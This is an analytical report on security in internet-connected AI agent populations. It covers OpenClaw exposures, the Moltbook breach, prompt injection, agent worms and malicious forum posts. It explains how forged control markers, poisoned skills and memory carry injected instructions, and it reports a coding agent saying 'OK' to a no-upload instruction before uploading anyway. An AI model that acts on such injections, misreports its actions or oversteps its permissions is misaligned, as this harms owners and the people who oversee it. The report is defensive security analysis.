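# Security failures in large populations of internet-connected AI agents: exposed credentials, prompt injection and hijacked infrastructure

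## What agent populations are and where their security can fail

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can use tools, keep files and act without a person approving each step. Its output can directly send an email, make a payment or run a command on a computer, whereas a chatbot returns text to a person who decides what to do with it. Since early 2026, very large numbers of these agents have run on the open internet, many of them on individuals' own computers, with their owners' passwords stored there and a steady stream of messages coming in from other agents. Their passwords and keys leak, outsiders insert instructions into what they read, and attackers take over the machines they run on. Agents also sometimes break into other people's systems.

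### One agent's working day

An agent's model only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, the harness, turns that output into commands, file reads and network requests, then feeds the results back to the model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that any security analysis has to consider the two together. The model supplies inference and planning, but the harness limits the damage the agent can do because it provides the memory, tools, credentials, approval rules and access to files and networks. A model on a machine with no network connection cannot send data anywhere, however it was trained. If the harness has too many permissions, even a sound model can do great harm.

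OpenClaw is a free, open-source harness of this kind. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and connect it to a model from a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Suppose a freelance designer runs an OpenClaw agent. In the morning she asks it over Telegram to go through the night's email and chase a late invoice. OpenClaw's documentation also lists WhatsApp, Discord, Signal, iMessage and Slack among the many channels she could use. She could also give it orders through the control panel, the web interface where owners configure their agents.

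Before the model processes the designer's message, the harness loads workspace files, which hold instructions or memory. It loads them again in later sessions. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes one file for operating instructions, another for persona and limits, and an optional one for what the agent has learned about its user. These files and the message go into the context window, the single stream of text that a model reads before it answers.

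The model's output then requests access to the inbox. To open it, the harness needs a credential, which is a password, API key or access token that lets its holder act on an account or service. OpenClaw keeps credentials in a separate directory and warns users not to put secrets in the workspace. But according to its documentation, the workspace is only the default working folder, and file tools can reach the rest of the machine unless the owner turns on a sandbox, an isolated environment whose contents cannot change the host machine or the agent's lasting files. Without a sandbox, the tool that opens the invoice may also be able to open the file containing the email password.

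The agent cannot handle the invoice's format, so it installs a skill, a package of instructions and sometimes code that gives an agent a new ability. In the afternoon it checks a forum for agents every half hour. The designer has long since gone out, but the agent "keeps running whether or not you're talking to it", as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* puts it. In the evening it writes notes to a memory file, some of which will return to its context window tomorrow.

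By then the context window has held text from the designer, strangers who emailed her, the skill's author and possibly many other agents, but only the designer was authorized to give the agent instructions.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw as a hobby. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates its first recorded code to 25 November 2025 and counted 196,000 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) by 15 February 2026. Early security reports use the older names Clawdbot and Moltbot, which Steinberger dropped within days of each other at the end of January. In February he joined OpenAI, and The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents* reported that the project would pass to a foundation with OpenAI's support. By July that foundation was a registered non-profit with paid staff. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases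 with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to installation, memory, skills, security and collaboration in version 2.0, released at the end of August, but owners still had to switch on the sandbox themselves.

Nobody has a good count of how many copies are running. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the project's own telemetry for more than 40,000 active instances in April 2026. OpenClaw claimed 4.5 million new "claws" every week when it announced the foundation in July. Three months of growth can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold, so the two figures probably count different things. The first may count running installations and the second every agent anyone creates, however briefly, but the announcement does not define a claw. Tens of thousands of running copies is the safer lower bound.

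ClawHub is the marketplace where OpenClaw users share skills. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, reports that security researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill there on 26 January 2026, when it was called ClawdHub. Any user can publish a skill. Zhang and colleagues found that the only check was an automated malware scan, with no mandatory code review, and that an installed package ran with all the agent's privileges. By July, the Chinese company Tencent had assigned full-time maintainers to OpenClaw's security and to ClawHub.

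Moltbook is a Reddit-like forum where only agents may post and vote, while people look on. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, launched it on 28 January 2026. In the site's second week, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) noted that some people had got in by posing as agents. Meta bought the site in March. On 1 October, Moltbook listed 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, had a verified human owner, according to *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian business magazine Exame's analysis of some 24,500 posts. The analysis cautions that registrations do not measure active users. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, whereas the ten busiest accounts wrote 6% when the forum first became famous.

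An agent joins Moltbook by fetching text from the internet and doing what it says. A screenshot of the site's front page on Willison's weblog shows a single sentence for the owner to pass on, which tells the agent to read a page on Moltbook's website and follow the instructions there. The agent registers and receives an access key, and the owner can then claim the account. In this case the owner has asked the agent to follow the fetched instructions, whereas an attacker needs it to do so without the owner's request.

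### Why models mistake reading matter for orders

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a page, message or file that the agent reads while working, so the attacker doesn't need to contact the agent directly.

Prompt injection works because of how a model produces text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it: p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The expression doesn't include who wrote each token, and as Zhang and colleagues put it, every token in the window influences the output regardless of where it came from. Harnesses add labels that separate an owner's message from a fetched web page, and developers train models to give the owner's message more weight. But the labels are tokens too, and clever or merely unusual wording can disrupt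 this learned preference. Outsiders can also forge the labels. MITRE describes a demonstration by the security company HiddenLayer in which a web page imitated OpenClaw's control markers, and the model then called a command-running tool that nobody had approved.

Safety rules have the same weakness when they exist only as text. OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md*, a template for developers, includes instructions not to leak private data and not to run destructive commands without asking. These rules are sensible, but they enter the context window as text, alongside whatever a stranger has written. OpenClaw also offers controls that the harness enforces in code, such as lists of approved commands. These are harder to bypass as long as the agent cannot edit its own settings, but MITRE's cases include attacks that changed those settings first.

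Memory lets untrusted text affect an agent long after the agent reads it. The OpenClaw systems that MITRE examined stored web pages, user commands and skill output in memory in the same form, with no trust level or expiry date. An agent could read a sentence on a web page on Monday and retrieve it on Thursday with nothing to distinguish it from the rest of its memory.

Unlike prompt injection, an ordinary software bug can be removed by correcting the code. In February 2026 a researcher found that one click on a crafted link could let an attacker run commands on an OpenClaw user's computer over the network, which is called remote code execution. The fault was in particular lines of particular versions, was given a number in the public register of vulnerabilities, and is absent from corrected copies. Databases once had a problem closer to prompt injection, when attackers typed commands into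 fields meant for names and addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately, which isn't possible with a language model because it receives both through the same channel.

Some direct evidence suggests that the weakness lies in the design. When Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack on OpenClaw to Hermes Agent, a harness with a separate codebase and additional security mechanisms, it infected agents at comparable rates. They also found large differences between the five models they tried, so training does affect the attack success rate, the share of trials in which an attack reaches its stated goal. But no known training method reduces that rate to zero for prompt injection, as a patch does for the one-click fault.

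### From a leaked key to a hijacked machine

Some credentials give access to an agent itself, such as the login to its control panel or its key to Moltbook, a forum for agents. Others give access to the services it uses, such as email, cloud storage and the paid account with the model's provider. Whoever gets the first kind tends to get the second. In January 2026 a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. According to MITRE, this access exposed credentials for connected services in the configuration file, and commands typed into the chat led to full administrative rights inside the container where the agent ran. Moltbook had a similar flaw in its first week. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports that an open database let anyone post as any agent on the site.

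An attacker who controls one agent can use it to send instructions to others. Putting these instructions in content the next agent reads, such as a forum post, a group chat message or a skill recommendation, is called indirect prompt injection. The recipient may act on them only once, but in an agent worm, each compromised agent compromises others without further work by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues achieved this in a closed laboratory network.

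Attackers who control an agent also gain access to the computer it runs on. They can inspect that computer, use up its processing power and its owner's paid model usage, or have the agent fetch new instructions from a server at regular intervals. They can then use stored credentials to reach other systems, which may let them take control of more agents and repeat the process.

Attacks can start partway through the sequence. HiddenLayer's demonstration began with a web page rather than a leaked credential, and ended with instructions that persisted into the agent's future sessions and a remote server issuing commands. The last stage does not always need an attacker either, since Matsuoka counts among real incidents some in which agents crossed a security boundary on their own. He rightly cautions that demonstrating each step separately does not show that the whole sequence has happened. He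 is most concerned about a hidden instruction that lies dormant in many agents until a trigger sets off destruction everywhere at once, but he found no public record of this in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

### What numbers add

Agents that share software can all be compromised through the same flaw. Suppose that each of 40,000 agents has a 1% chance of compromise in a given month. If the chances are independent, the expected number of victims is 400, with a standard deviation of √(40,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 20, so a month with 500 victims practically never happens. If the 1% is instead the chance that someone exploits a flaw all the agents share, the expected number is still 400, but on average one month in 100 has 40,000 victims and the others have none. Real populations fall somewhere between these cases because owners choose different models, settings and versions. Matsuoka singles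 out correlated compromise as a reason why familiar assumptions about independent failures break down, and he points out that it requires no worm, since a popular skill or a bad update reaches everyone through the usual channels.

Agents also share channels, where a few accounts do much of the posting. On Moltbook, 80% of the recent posts in Exame's sample were in one general community out of more than 33,000. An attacker who controlled a handful of prolific accounts could therefore put text where a great many agents might see it, though a sample of posts can't show how many would read it. The low share of verified owners and the suspicion that people write much of the material matter less here than in debates about machine autonomy, because a malicious post contains the same text whether a person or an agent wrote it.

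Those words can do harm because of how agents treat each other. Zhang and colleagues observe that agents in shared channels routinely act on information from their peers without distinguishing it from their owner's directives. A compromised agent therefore doesn't need valuable access of its own. An agent that can only draft messages may still pass an instruction to another that holds the keys to a company's cloud servers.

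Most owners check on their agents too rarely to keep up with all this. Moltbook recommends that agents check in every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, and Exame found three accounts posting about every three minutes, well over the site's public limit. An owner who reviews her agent's activity each evening is dozens of exchanges behind.

### Kinds of evidence

Matsuoka grades evidence about attacks in four levels: controlled experiments, observations of real systems or released software, confirmed compromises in the wild, and conjecture. Each level supports different claims, so a strong result at one does not carry over to the next. Internet scans and breach reports show which systems were open to attack, but seldom who got in. Studies of posts and skills count malicious texts, but usually don't establish how many agents acted on them. When researchers attack real products, they prove that a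 weakness exists in software people use, under conditions the researchers chose. Laboratory experiments measure success rates in populations that the experimenters designed. Epidemic models apply those rates, along with any errors in them, to populations far larger than anyone has tested. Investigations of actual incidents provide the most direct evidence, but there are few of them, and the companies involved wrote some of the accounts. Trials of defences show only how well they work against the attacks the testers tried, and an attacker who knows the defence will try others.

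## Breach reports and internet scans: leaked keys and open control panels

### Moltbook's open database

On the evening of 31 January 2026, three days after Moltbook opened, the cloud-security company Wiz told the site's maintainer that anyone on the internet could read its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the company's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and read the code that the site sends to every browser. Within minutes they found the database's address and a key to it.

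Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database hosting service that expects customers to put this key in their web pages. The key does no more than identify the project as long as the customer has switched on row-level security, a set of rules inside the database that decide who may read or change each row of a table. Under such rules, a stranger who asks for the list of agents gets an empty reply or an error. Moltbook had no such rules, so the database treated anyone with the public key as an administrator, and Wiz traces the breach to this one setting. Schlicht, the founder, had said publicly that AI built the site and that he had not written a line of its code.

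The researchers' first test query returned the access tokens of Moltbook's most popular agents. They then queried nonexistent tables, and the error messages contained hints about the names of real ones. They also used a second query interface to map the whole database, which held about 4.75 million records.

One table held a token for every registered agent, about 1.5 million. A token lets its holder post and send messages as that agent, but it does not give access to the owner's computer or email. The breach affected only about 17,000 owners, who had an average of 88 agents each because nothing stopped one person from registering agents in bulk with a short script.

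Another table held 4,060 unencrypted private conversations between agents. Some contained keys to other services, including OpenAI keys that one agent had passed to another. A fault in the forum could therefore cause an owner to lose control of a paid OpenAI account, even though the forum did not require the key.

The number of exposed email addresses is less certain. Wiz's headline figure is 35,000, but its report also describes a table of more than 17,000 owners and another of 29,631 additional addresses from people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. Together, the tables have more than 46,000 entries. Many owners' records probably had no email address, since Wiz's own query skipped empty ones, but the report does not explain the difference. News stories that give different totals may all be based on this report.

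### Why write access was worse

Visitors could also change the database, even after Moltbook's first two fixes had stopped them from reading the sensitive tables. Wiz confirmed this by altering an existing post.

The ability to edit posts is more dangerous than a stolen token, which gives an attacker control of only one forum account. Edited posts reach other people's agents, which have access to their owners' files and email. An attacker could have added instructions to a popular post by a well-known agent, and every agent that later fetched the post would have taken them into its context window. This would have been indirect prompt injection, with no need for the attacker to build an audience. The damage is also harder to undo, because Moltbook can cancel a stolen token but cannot remove text that an agent has saved in its own memory. Wiz only changed a post to a harmless notice, so its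 test proved that an attacker could deliver instructions but did not measure how many agents would have obeyed them.

The repairs took just under three hours from Wiz's report at 22:06 UTC. Moltbook closed the tables of agents, owners and administrators at 23:29, and those for messages, notifications, votes and follows at 00:13 on 1 February. Wiz discovered the write access at 00:31, and Moltbook blocked it 13 minutes later. At 00:50 Wiz found three more open tables, including the one with 29,631 email addresses, and by 01:00 Moltbook had secured those too. The timeline includes no replacement of the exposed tokens, and closing the tables did not affect any copies already made.

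Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security company Dvuln had independently found the same fault, and 404 Media reported his discovery. It is not known whether anyone else copied the database. Two parties found it open within days of the site's launch, so a third may well have done so and kept quiet, but no evidence of that has come out.

### How a scan recognises an agent

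The Moltbook breach exposed agents' accounts on one platform. Security companies scan the internet to find agents that are themselves exposed. They send short requests to every public address, store the replies and search them for signs of particular software. An OpenClaw control panel that is reachable from the internet returns a web page with the product's name in its title.

*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports the first widely cited count of exposed OpenClaw instances. Censys searched its records for page titles with OpenClaw's two older names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and found 21,639 on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week before.

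A page's title is one of several fingerprints that can identify a control panel. Hunt.io's *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026) compared a number of them in early February. A search by title found 17,590 instances, a search by the technical headers that a server sends ahead of a page found 8,260, and a search by the page's exact content found about 6,800. Most of the gap arose because the company limited the header and content searches to OpenClaw's usual ports (a port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections). A scan of the default port alone would have missed slightly more than half of the panels found by title. Most of those missed panels answered on the ordinary web ports.

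Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that the security company SecurityScorecard found 24,034 instances by searching page titles, then 40,214 by searching for the small icon that a browser shows beside a title. Of these 40,214, 23,505 had an active control panel. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* adds that the 40,214 instances shared 28,663 internet addresses. One machine can answer on several ports, so the count may include the same agent more than once. SecurityScorecard's count of active panels, the strictest measure, is within 10% of what Censys had found nine days earlier.

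All these scans miss many agents on home computers. A home router normally blocks unrequested incoming connections, so a scanner can't reach the control panel behind it. Hunt.io looked up who owned 2,500 of the addresses it had found, and 98.6% belonged to cloud and hosting companies. Its researchers conclude that most users had deliberately installed OpenClaw on a server. If the designer in the earlier example ran her agent on her laptop, these scans would probably miss it, however badly she had configured it.

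### Why the totals disagree

Later counts came from a wider range of sources. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported a new total from SecurityScorecard's running count. For *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), the security blogger CyberDesserts searched Censys's data for machines that had answered on one of four ports since 30 March. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gave Censys's own figures for control panels.

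| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | What the count covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | control panels seen by Censys | Help Net Security |
| 31 January | 21,639 | pages with either of two older titles | Censys |
| 3 February | 17,590 | pages with any of three titles | Hunt.io |
| 9 February | 40,214 | pages with OpenClaw's icon | Techzine |
| by 12 February | over 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's running count | Constantinescu |
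| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys data, four ports only | CyberDesserts |
| 7 April | 85,478 | control panels seen by Censys | Help Net Security |
| July | over 54,000 | control panels seen by Censys | Sabin |

The jump from 40,214 to 135,000 within days is the hardest to explain. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the growth to new users and notes that it is unusual, since the first scan for a flaw normally finds the most machines and later scans find fewer as owners install the fix. New users surely account for part of the growth, but a running count would also rise if it added new addresses faster than it dropped machines that had gone offline. The article does not explain how its count treats offline machines.

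CyberDesserts concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, from 135,000 to 63,070 on 31 March. The two figures aren't comparable, because they come from different companies using different methods, and the March search left out the web ports where Hunt.io had found about half of the panels. A week after the March search, Censys counted 85,478.

An even larger figure that spring came from an executive at the security company Cato Networks, who ran a live Censys search during an interview. According to a report by the technology site VentureBeat, carried by Claw Times, he or she announced almost half a million instances, up from 230,000 a week earlier. Censys's published counts are all far lower. A search that matches any mention of a product's name, rather than its control panel, can easily produce such a large number.

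Censys's figures are the best guide to the trend because one company collected them. If it counted the same way in April and July, the number of exposed panels fell by more than a third. Some owners will have shut down their agents, and others will have hidden the panel behind a private connection. As CyberDesserts points out, a hidden panel drops out of the count, but the agent is no safer in other respects because it keeps the same permissions and still reads strangers' text.

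In April Censys found twice as many panels online as the 40,000 active instances in the project's own telemetry. Censys may have counted some panels twice, and some owners presumably send no telemetry. Either way, 40,000 looks low as an estimate of the total number of agents.

### From a visible panel to an open one

These reports call a control panel "exposed" if a stranger can load its login page, even if they can't log in. Censys found that most of the instances it saw on 31 January required a token to view or do anything.

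O'Reilly checked a few dozen control panels by hand in January and found eight completely open, according to Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза* (2026), a chronology of OpenClaw's security problems in a Russian hacking magazine. OpenClaw trusted any connection from the machine it ran on, because its design assumed that only the owner would be using that machine. But many servers use a reverse proxy, a program that accepts requests from the internet and forwards them to other programs on the same machine. When the proxy was misconfigured, every forwarded request appeared to come from the machine itself, so OpenClaw gave anyone on the internet the owner's access without a password.

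One owner had linked his Signal account to such a server. The pairing code was publicly readable, and O'Reilly found that scanning it with a phone would have given full access to the account. In the exposed-panel case that MITRE dates to 25 January, the researcher did not need prompt injection, because anyone who types a request into the panel has the owner's authority.

The reports conflict on whether the software or its owners were to blame for the exposure. Censys writes that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. That would mean tens of thousands of owners overrode a safe setting. SecurityScorecard, as Techzine reports, found that OpenClaw listened by default on every network interface, including the public internet, in which case many owners merely left an unsafe setting unchanged.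 Installation templates may explain part of the conflict. Strobes, a security company, infers from the clustering of exposed panels at certain cloud providers that people were copying the same insecure set-up hundreds of times. If so, a single template could have exposed many panels even if OpenClaw's own default was safe.

By CyberDesserts' count, about half of the instances visible on 31 March ran on the servers of three Chinese companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. This concentration makes correlated failure more likely, since a single fault in one provider's template could expose thousands of agents at once. Hunt.io points out that it also means a handful of companies could warn a large share of the owners.

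### The one-click flaw

The one-click attack on OpenClaw exploits a flaw listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-25253, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attack takes milliseconds and begins when an owner clicks a link to a page the attacker has prepared. The page makes the owner's browser connect to OpenClaw and hand over the token that protects the control panel. According to MITRE, the attacker can then use the token to change the agent's settings so that it runs commands outside the sandbox without asking for confirmation.

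The attack works even if OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine, because the owner's browser runs on that machine. As with the proxy error, OpenClaw treats a stranger's request as the owner's because it arrives locally, this time through the owner's browser instead of a proxy.

A laptop behind a home router, invisible to Censys, was just as open to the one-click attack as a server in a data centre. Even with an exposed server, the attacker still had to get the owner to click. Techzine lists two other serious flaws from the same weeks. One let a malicious project path run commands through OpenClaw's Mac app, and the other let commands escape from a sandbox. As described, neither lets a stranger take over an agent just by connecting to its panel. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* nevertheless said that attackers could seize most observed deployments without any action by the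 user. That was true of panels without authentication, but the published flaws do not support it for the rest.

OpenClaw fixed all three flaws in a version released on 29 January, but owners had to install it themselves. Techzine reports that most of the instances SecurityScorecard found were running older versions.

### Was it really 63%?

Infosecurity Magazine and TechRadar both report that 63% of the observed deployments were vulnerable. The same articles, or others drawing on the same research, also give the number of instances open to remote code execution, 12,812. These figures do not fit together:

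- 12,812 is 32% of the 40,214 instances.
- It is 45% of the 28,663 addresses.
- It is 55% of the 23,505 active control panels.

The figure in SecurityScorecard's own article is 35.4%, which is close to the first of these. The 63% could still be correct for some other group. For example, 12,812 is 63% of about 20,300, so the figure would make sense if SecurityScorecard could read the software version on only that many instances, but this explanation doesn't appear in any of the reports. Until someone publishes the denominator, "about a third of the instances found" is the safer summary.

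Even that third is inferred from version numbers. Scanning companies usually read or infer which version a machine is running and look up its known flaws, without attacking the machine. OpenClaw made this easy because its control panel sent the version number to the browser on loading, a leak that the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) lists as a medium-severity flaw. Strobes describes a cruder method. In one set of exposed panels, 78% still showed an older product name, and the company took these to be unpatched because the final name change came at almost the same time as the fixes. That is a reasonable guess, but a vulnerable version may still be hard to attack if its owner never clicks on strange links.

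### How slowly owners update

In its annual report, released in October, Censys (2026) counted 267,915 machines exposing AI-related software in July, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. n8n, a platform for connecting AI agents to services such as Slack and Google Drive, ranked first with 113,926 servers, and OpenClaw ranked second. Both store the credentials for everything they connect to.

*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys could read the version on 89% of the n8n servers, and that about 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. Even when a project publishes fixes almost daily, most of its users can remain exposed if they install the software once and never update it. In January, attackers also published n8n add-ons that posed as ordinary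 integrations, and at least eight of these collected credentials while people's workflows ran.

The report's figures for older business software suggest that owners upgrade when a serious flaw is disclosed or exploited. Before October 2024, a median of 1.9% of exposed servers running Cleo's software, which transfers files between companies, moved to a newer version each month. After the disclosure of a critical flaw, the rate rose to 38.4%, and by January 2025, once criminals were exploiting the software, 63% had upgraded. But across the four products that Censys followed for more than two years, the share of machines running the oldest versions barely changed. Help Net Security reports that these machines are probably abandoned.

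Abandoned agents could be worse than abandoned file servers. An OpenClaw agent whose owner has lost interest may keep reading messages and checking forums, with valid credentials and software that is never updated. According to Claw Times, the project has no central way to update them all. Nobody has measured how many of the panels Censys counted belong to abandoned agents.

### Whether anyone got in

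None of these scans can show whether an intruder took anything or whether an owner was harmed as a result. Hinton notes that Censys cautions in its own report that exposure alone does not prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

Many retellings dropped this caution. TechRadar reported in a headline that OpenClaw agents were giving hackers "full control" of more than 28,000 systems, which matches SecurityScorecard's count of addresses with a reachable panel. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's public monitor of AI incidents, states that researchers had confirmed data breaches and takeovers in several countries. The scans described here did not confirm any breaches or takeovers, and the OECD page discloses that a language model wrote its summary.

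SecurityScorecard found that 549 exposed instances matched earlier breach activity, which Infosecurity Magazine presents as a sign that attackers were already getting into agents. Strobes gives a far higher figure, about 53,300, for instances on infrastructure with a record in past breaches. Total exposure in SecurityScorecard's count had only a little more than tripled, so the nearly hundredfold rise must largely reflect a change in the matching method. The link between these breaches and OpenClaw is also weak, because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers and a breach recorded against an address may have happened before the agent was there.

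There is better evidence that people were looking for exposed agents. SANS Internet Storm Center, a volunteer network that monitors attacks, published the log of a decoy server that recorded 52 searches for files belonging to AI tools, including OpenClaw, between 10 March and 13 April. CyberDesserts, citing GreyNoise, a company that tracks internet scanning, reports that 9,993 addresses probed OpenClaw's default port on 31 March and that GreyNoise classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other software also uses that port, so not all of them were looking for agents. Both sources record attempts against any machine that was listening, and neither shows that an attempt succeeded against a real owner's agent.

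SecurityScorecard's head of threat research, Jeremy Turner, thought it "pretty safe to say" that somebody would try to turn the exposed instances into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Checking this prediction requires examining compromised machines, which scanners don't do.

### Leaks without an intruder

Agents can also leak credentials by sending them out during normal work. On Moltbook, for example, agents had already sent the OpenAI keys in private messages before anyone opened the database.

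A coding agent from xAI did something similar on a larger scale. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported in July that a researcher called Cereblab had caught the Grok coding agent uploading every project it worked on, in full, to xAI's servers almost as soon as it started. The upload included the project's Git history, which records earlier versions of every file. Programmers often save a password in a project by accident and delete it when they notice, but the history keeps a copy. The agent therefore uploaded secrets that were no longer in the current files and that their owners might reasonably have thought were gone.

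When a user told the agent never to upload a file, it replied "OK" and started the upload anyway. The option to stop xAI from using code to improve its models did not prevent uploads either. The harness most likely performed the upload, so the model had replied "OK" to an instruction it could not carry out.

The data leaked only to one company, and Hackaday gives no sign that anyone misused it. xAI promised to delete the code it had kept and added a setting that limits how long it keeps uploads, but users have to select it again in every session. To prevent uploads, they must find and change a separate global setting. Anyone whose project history ever contained a password would be wise to replace that password, because users can't check whether xAI has deleted its copies.

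## Corpus studies: malicious instructions in agents' posts and in shared skills

Internet scans find machines that a stranger could reach over the network, but an attacker can also reach an agent through what it reads. From February 2026, several research teams collected hundreds of thousands of Moltbook posts and sorted them by content. Security companies did much the same with the skills on ClawHub. Their main figures for dangerous material range from about 1% to more than 40%, mostly because each team counted something different.

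### What counts as harmful on Moltbook

For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the AI-security company 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts published by about 39,500 accounts between 28 January and 13 February. A language model classified 18.28% of the posts as harmful and divided those into three categories. Only 1.48% of all posts were malicious, such as scams, credential theft and destructive commands. Another 3.7% were toxic, which covered insults and hate speech. The largest category, at 12.88%, was "manipulative", which covered love-bombing, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and hostility to humans. This category might include a sermon from one of Moltbook's robot churches, which would be unlikely to put anyone's passwords at risk.

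Specialists checked about 400 posts by hand and adjusted the classifier's instructions as they went. They disagreed with the classifier most often about manipulative posts, and 10a Labs warns that this category may include too many posts but gives no error rate. A cybersecurity specialist also reviewed the posts the classifier flagged as malicious, so the 1.48% figure is more reliable than the 18.28% figure.

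Some of the malicious posts did not threaten agents. Software grouped the malicious posts by similarity into 74 classes, and the second-largest class, with 5.36% of the posts, consisted of two accounts' predictions that civilisation would collapse. Others were real attempts to attack agents or their machines. One offered free use of an expensive model through a stranger's server, which could then have read everything an agent sent and altered the replies. Another posed as a three-minute guide to becoming a citizen of an agents' government, and the software it recommended would have stolen API keys and added the machine to a botnet. A third asked other agents for their secret keys. Harmful posts often appeared in the middle of ordinary discussions about trading and automation.

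On 31 January two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. These posts could make up as much as a sixth of everything 10a Labs classed as harmful. In 1,884 of them, forged system markers accompanied instructions to upvote and follow, a simple form of prompt injection. If the classifier had labelled these 1,884 posts malicious, they would have made up more than half of the malicious category, but the largest class in that category contains only about 200 posts. Most of them therefore probably received a milder label. The 1.48% classed as malicious may leave out much of the forum's prompt injection while including financial scams and doomsday predictions.

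*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026; not the *AgentWorm* team) used keyword and pattern searches instead. It covered 27,269 agents, 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments over nine days. It reports that 28.7% of posts touched on safety, but its broad definition included talk about consciousness. A narrower detector found 15,915 attacks, or about 3% of posts and comments. It labelled 61.5% of these "API injection", apparently because they contained requests to a website's programming interface. Social engineering (tricking or persuading a target into acting against its own interests) made up 31.9%, and prompt injection only 3.7%.

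The team concludes that persuasion is the more effective attack. The four highest-scoring posts on the platform all urged agents towards "awakening" or autonomy, and attack posts scored on average six times as high as normal ones. But those four posts received about 2.8 million points between them, more than half the total for all attack posts. Votes are also a poor measure of persuasion on this site because they could be manipulated, and one of the team's own examples is a post explaining how, with working code. The team classes that post as prompt injection and puts a concealed comment telling agents to reply with a code word under "hidden instructions", although only the comment fits the usual definition of prompt injection. A successful appeal to throw off human control would also fit that definition, so the comparison between persuasion and prompt injection means little.

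*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) found "action-inducing" language in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. This is almost exactly 10a Labs' figure, but it measures something different. A post counted if it contained a single term from a list that included "use", "run", "should" and "how to", so a post telling agents that they should write shorter sentences would count. Neither Manik and Wang nor Zhang, Mei and colleagues report checking a sample by hand.

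Estimates for prompt injection alone differ by a factor of more than 20. Zhang, Mei and colleagues' attack detector implies about 590 cases, or 0.1% of posts and comments. Their separate scan for leaks found 5,105 matches, or about 1%, for phrases that try to manipulate agents, such as telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that Simula found prompt injection in 2.6% of content. Simula is the Norwegian research institute whose Moltbook archive Zhang's team and Manik and Wang both used. A keyword search can't distinguish an attack from a warning that quotes it, and security was among the most popular subjects on the forum.

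| Source | What it counted | Share | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | posts on any safety-related theme | 28.7% | none reported |
| Manik and Wang | posts with at least one action word | 18.4% | none reported |
| 10a Labs | toxic, manipulative or malicious posts | 18.28% | sample of about 400 |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | posts and comments that fit an attack pattern | about 3% | none reported |
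| 10a Labs | malicious posts only | 1.48% | specialist reviewed flagged posts |
| Zhang, Mei and colleagues | prompt injection, by the attack detector | 0.1% | none reported |

### Keys and passwords in public posts

Agents also published what looked like their own secrets. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the forum's first 12 days and removed personal data before releasing them. Their software found 48 strings that looked like API keys, 140 that looked like passwords and seven possible seed phrases, the lists of words that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone visiting the site could see these strings, unlike the keys in Moltbook's exposed database.

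Zhang, Mei and colleagues found 572 matches for API keys, from 101 agents, in a collection about a fifth of the size. Different search patterns probably explain much of the gap, since Brach and colleagues looked only for OpenAI-style keys.

Neither team reports that any of the keys worked. A pattern can match a made-up example, and a search for whatever follows the word "password" will find many things that are not passwords. Some published keys are bait, like the one in the post offering free use of an expensive model. There are therefore probably fewer real leaks than matches, though a single working seed phrase is enough to empty a wallet.

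### How many accounts were really agents

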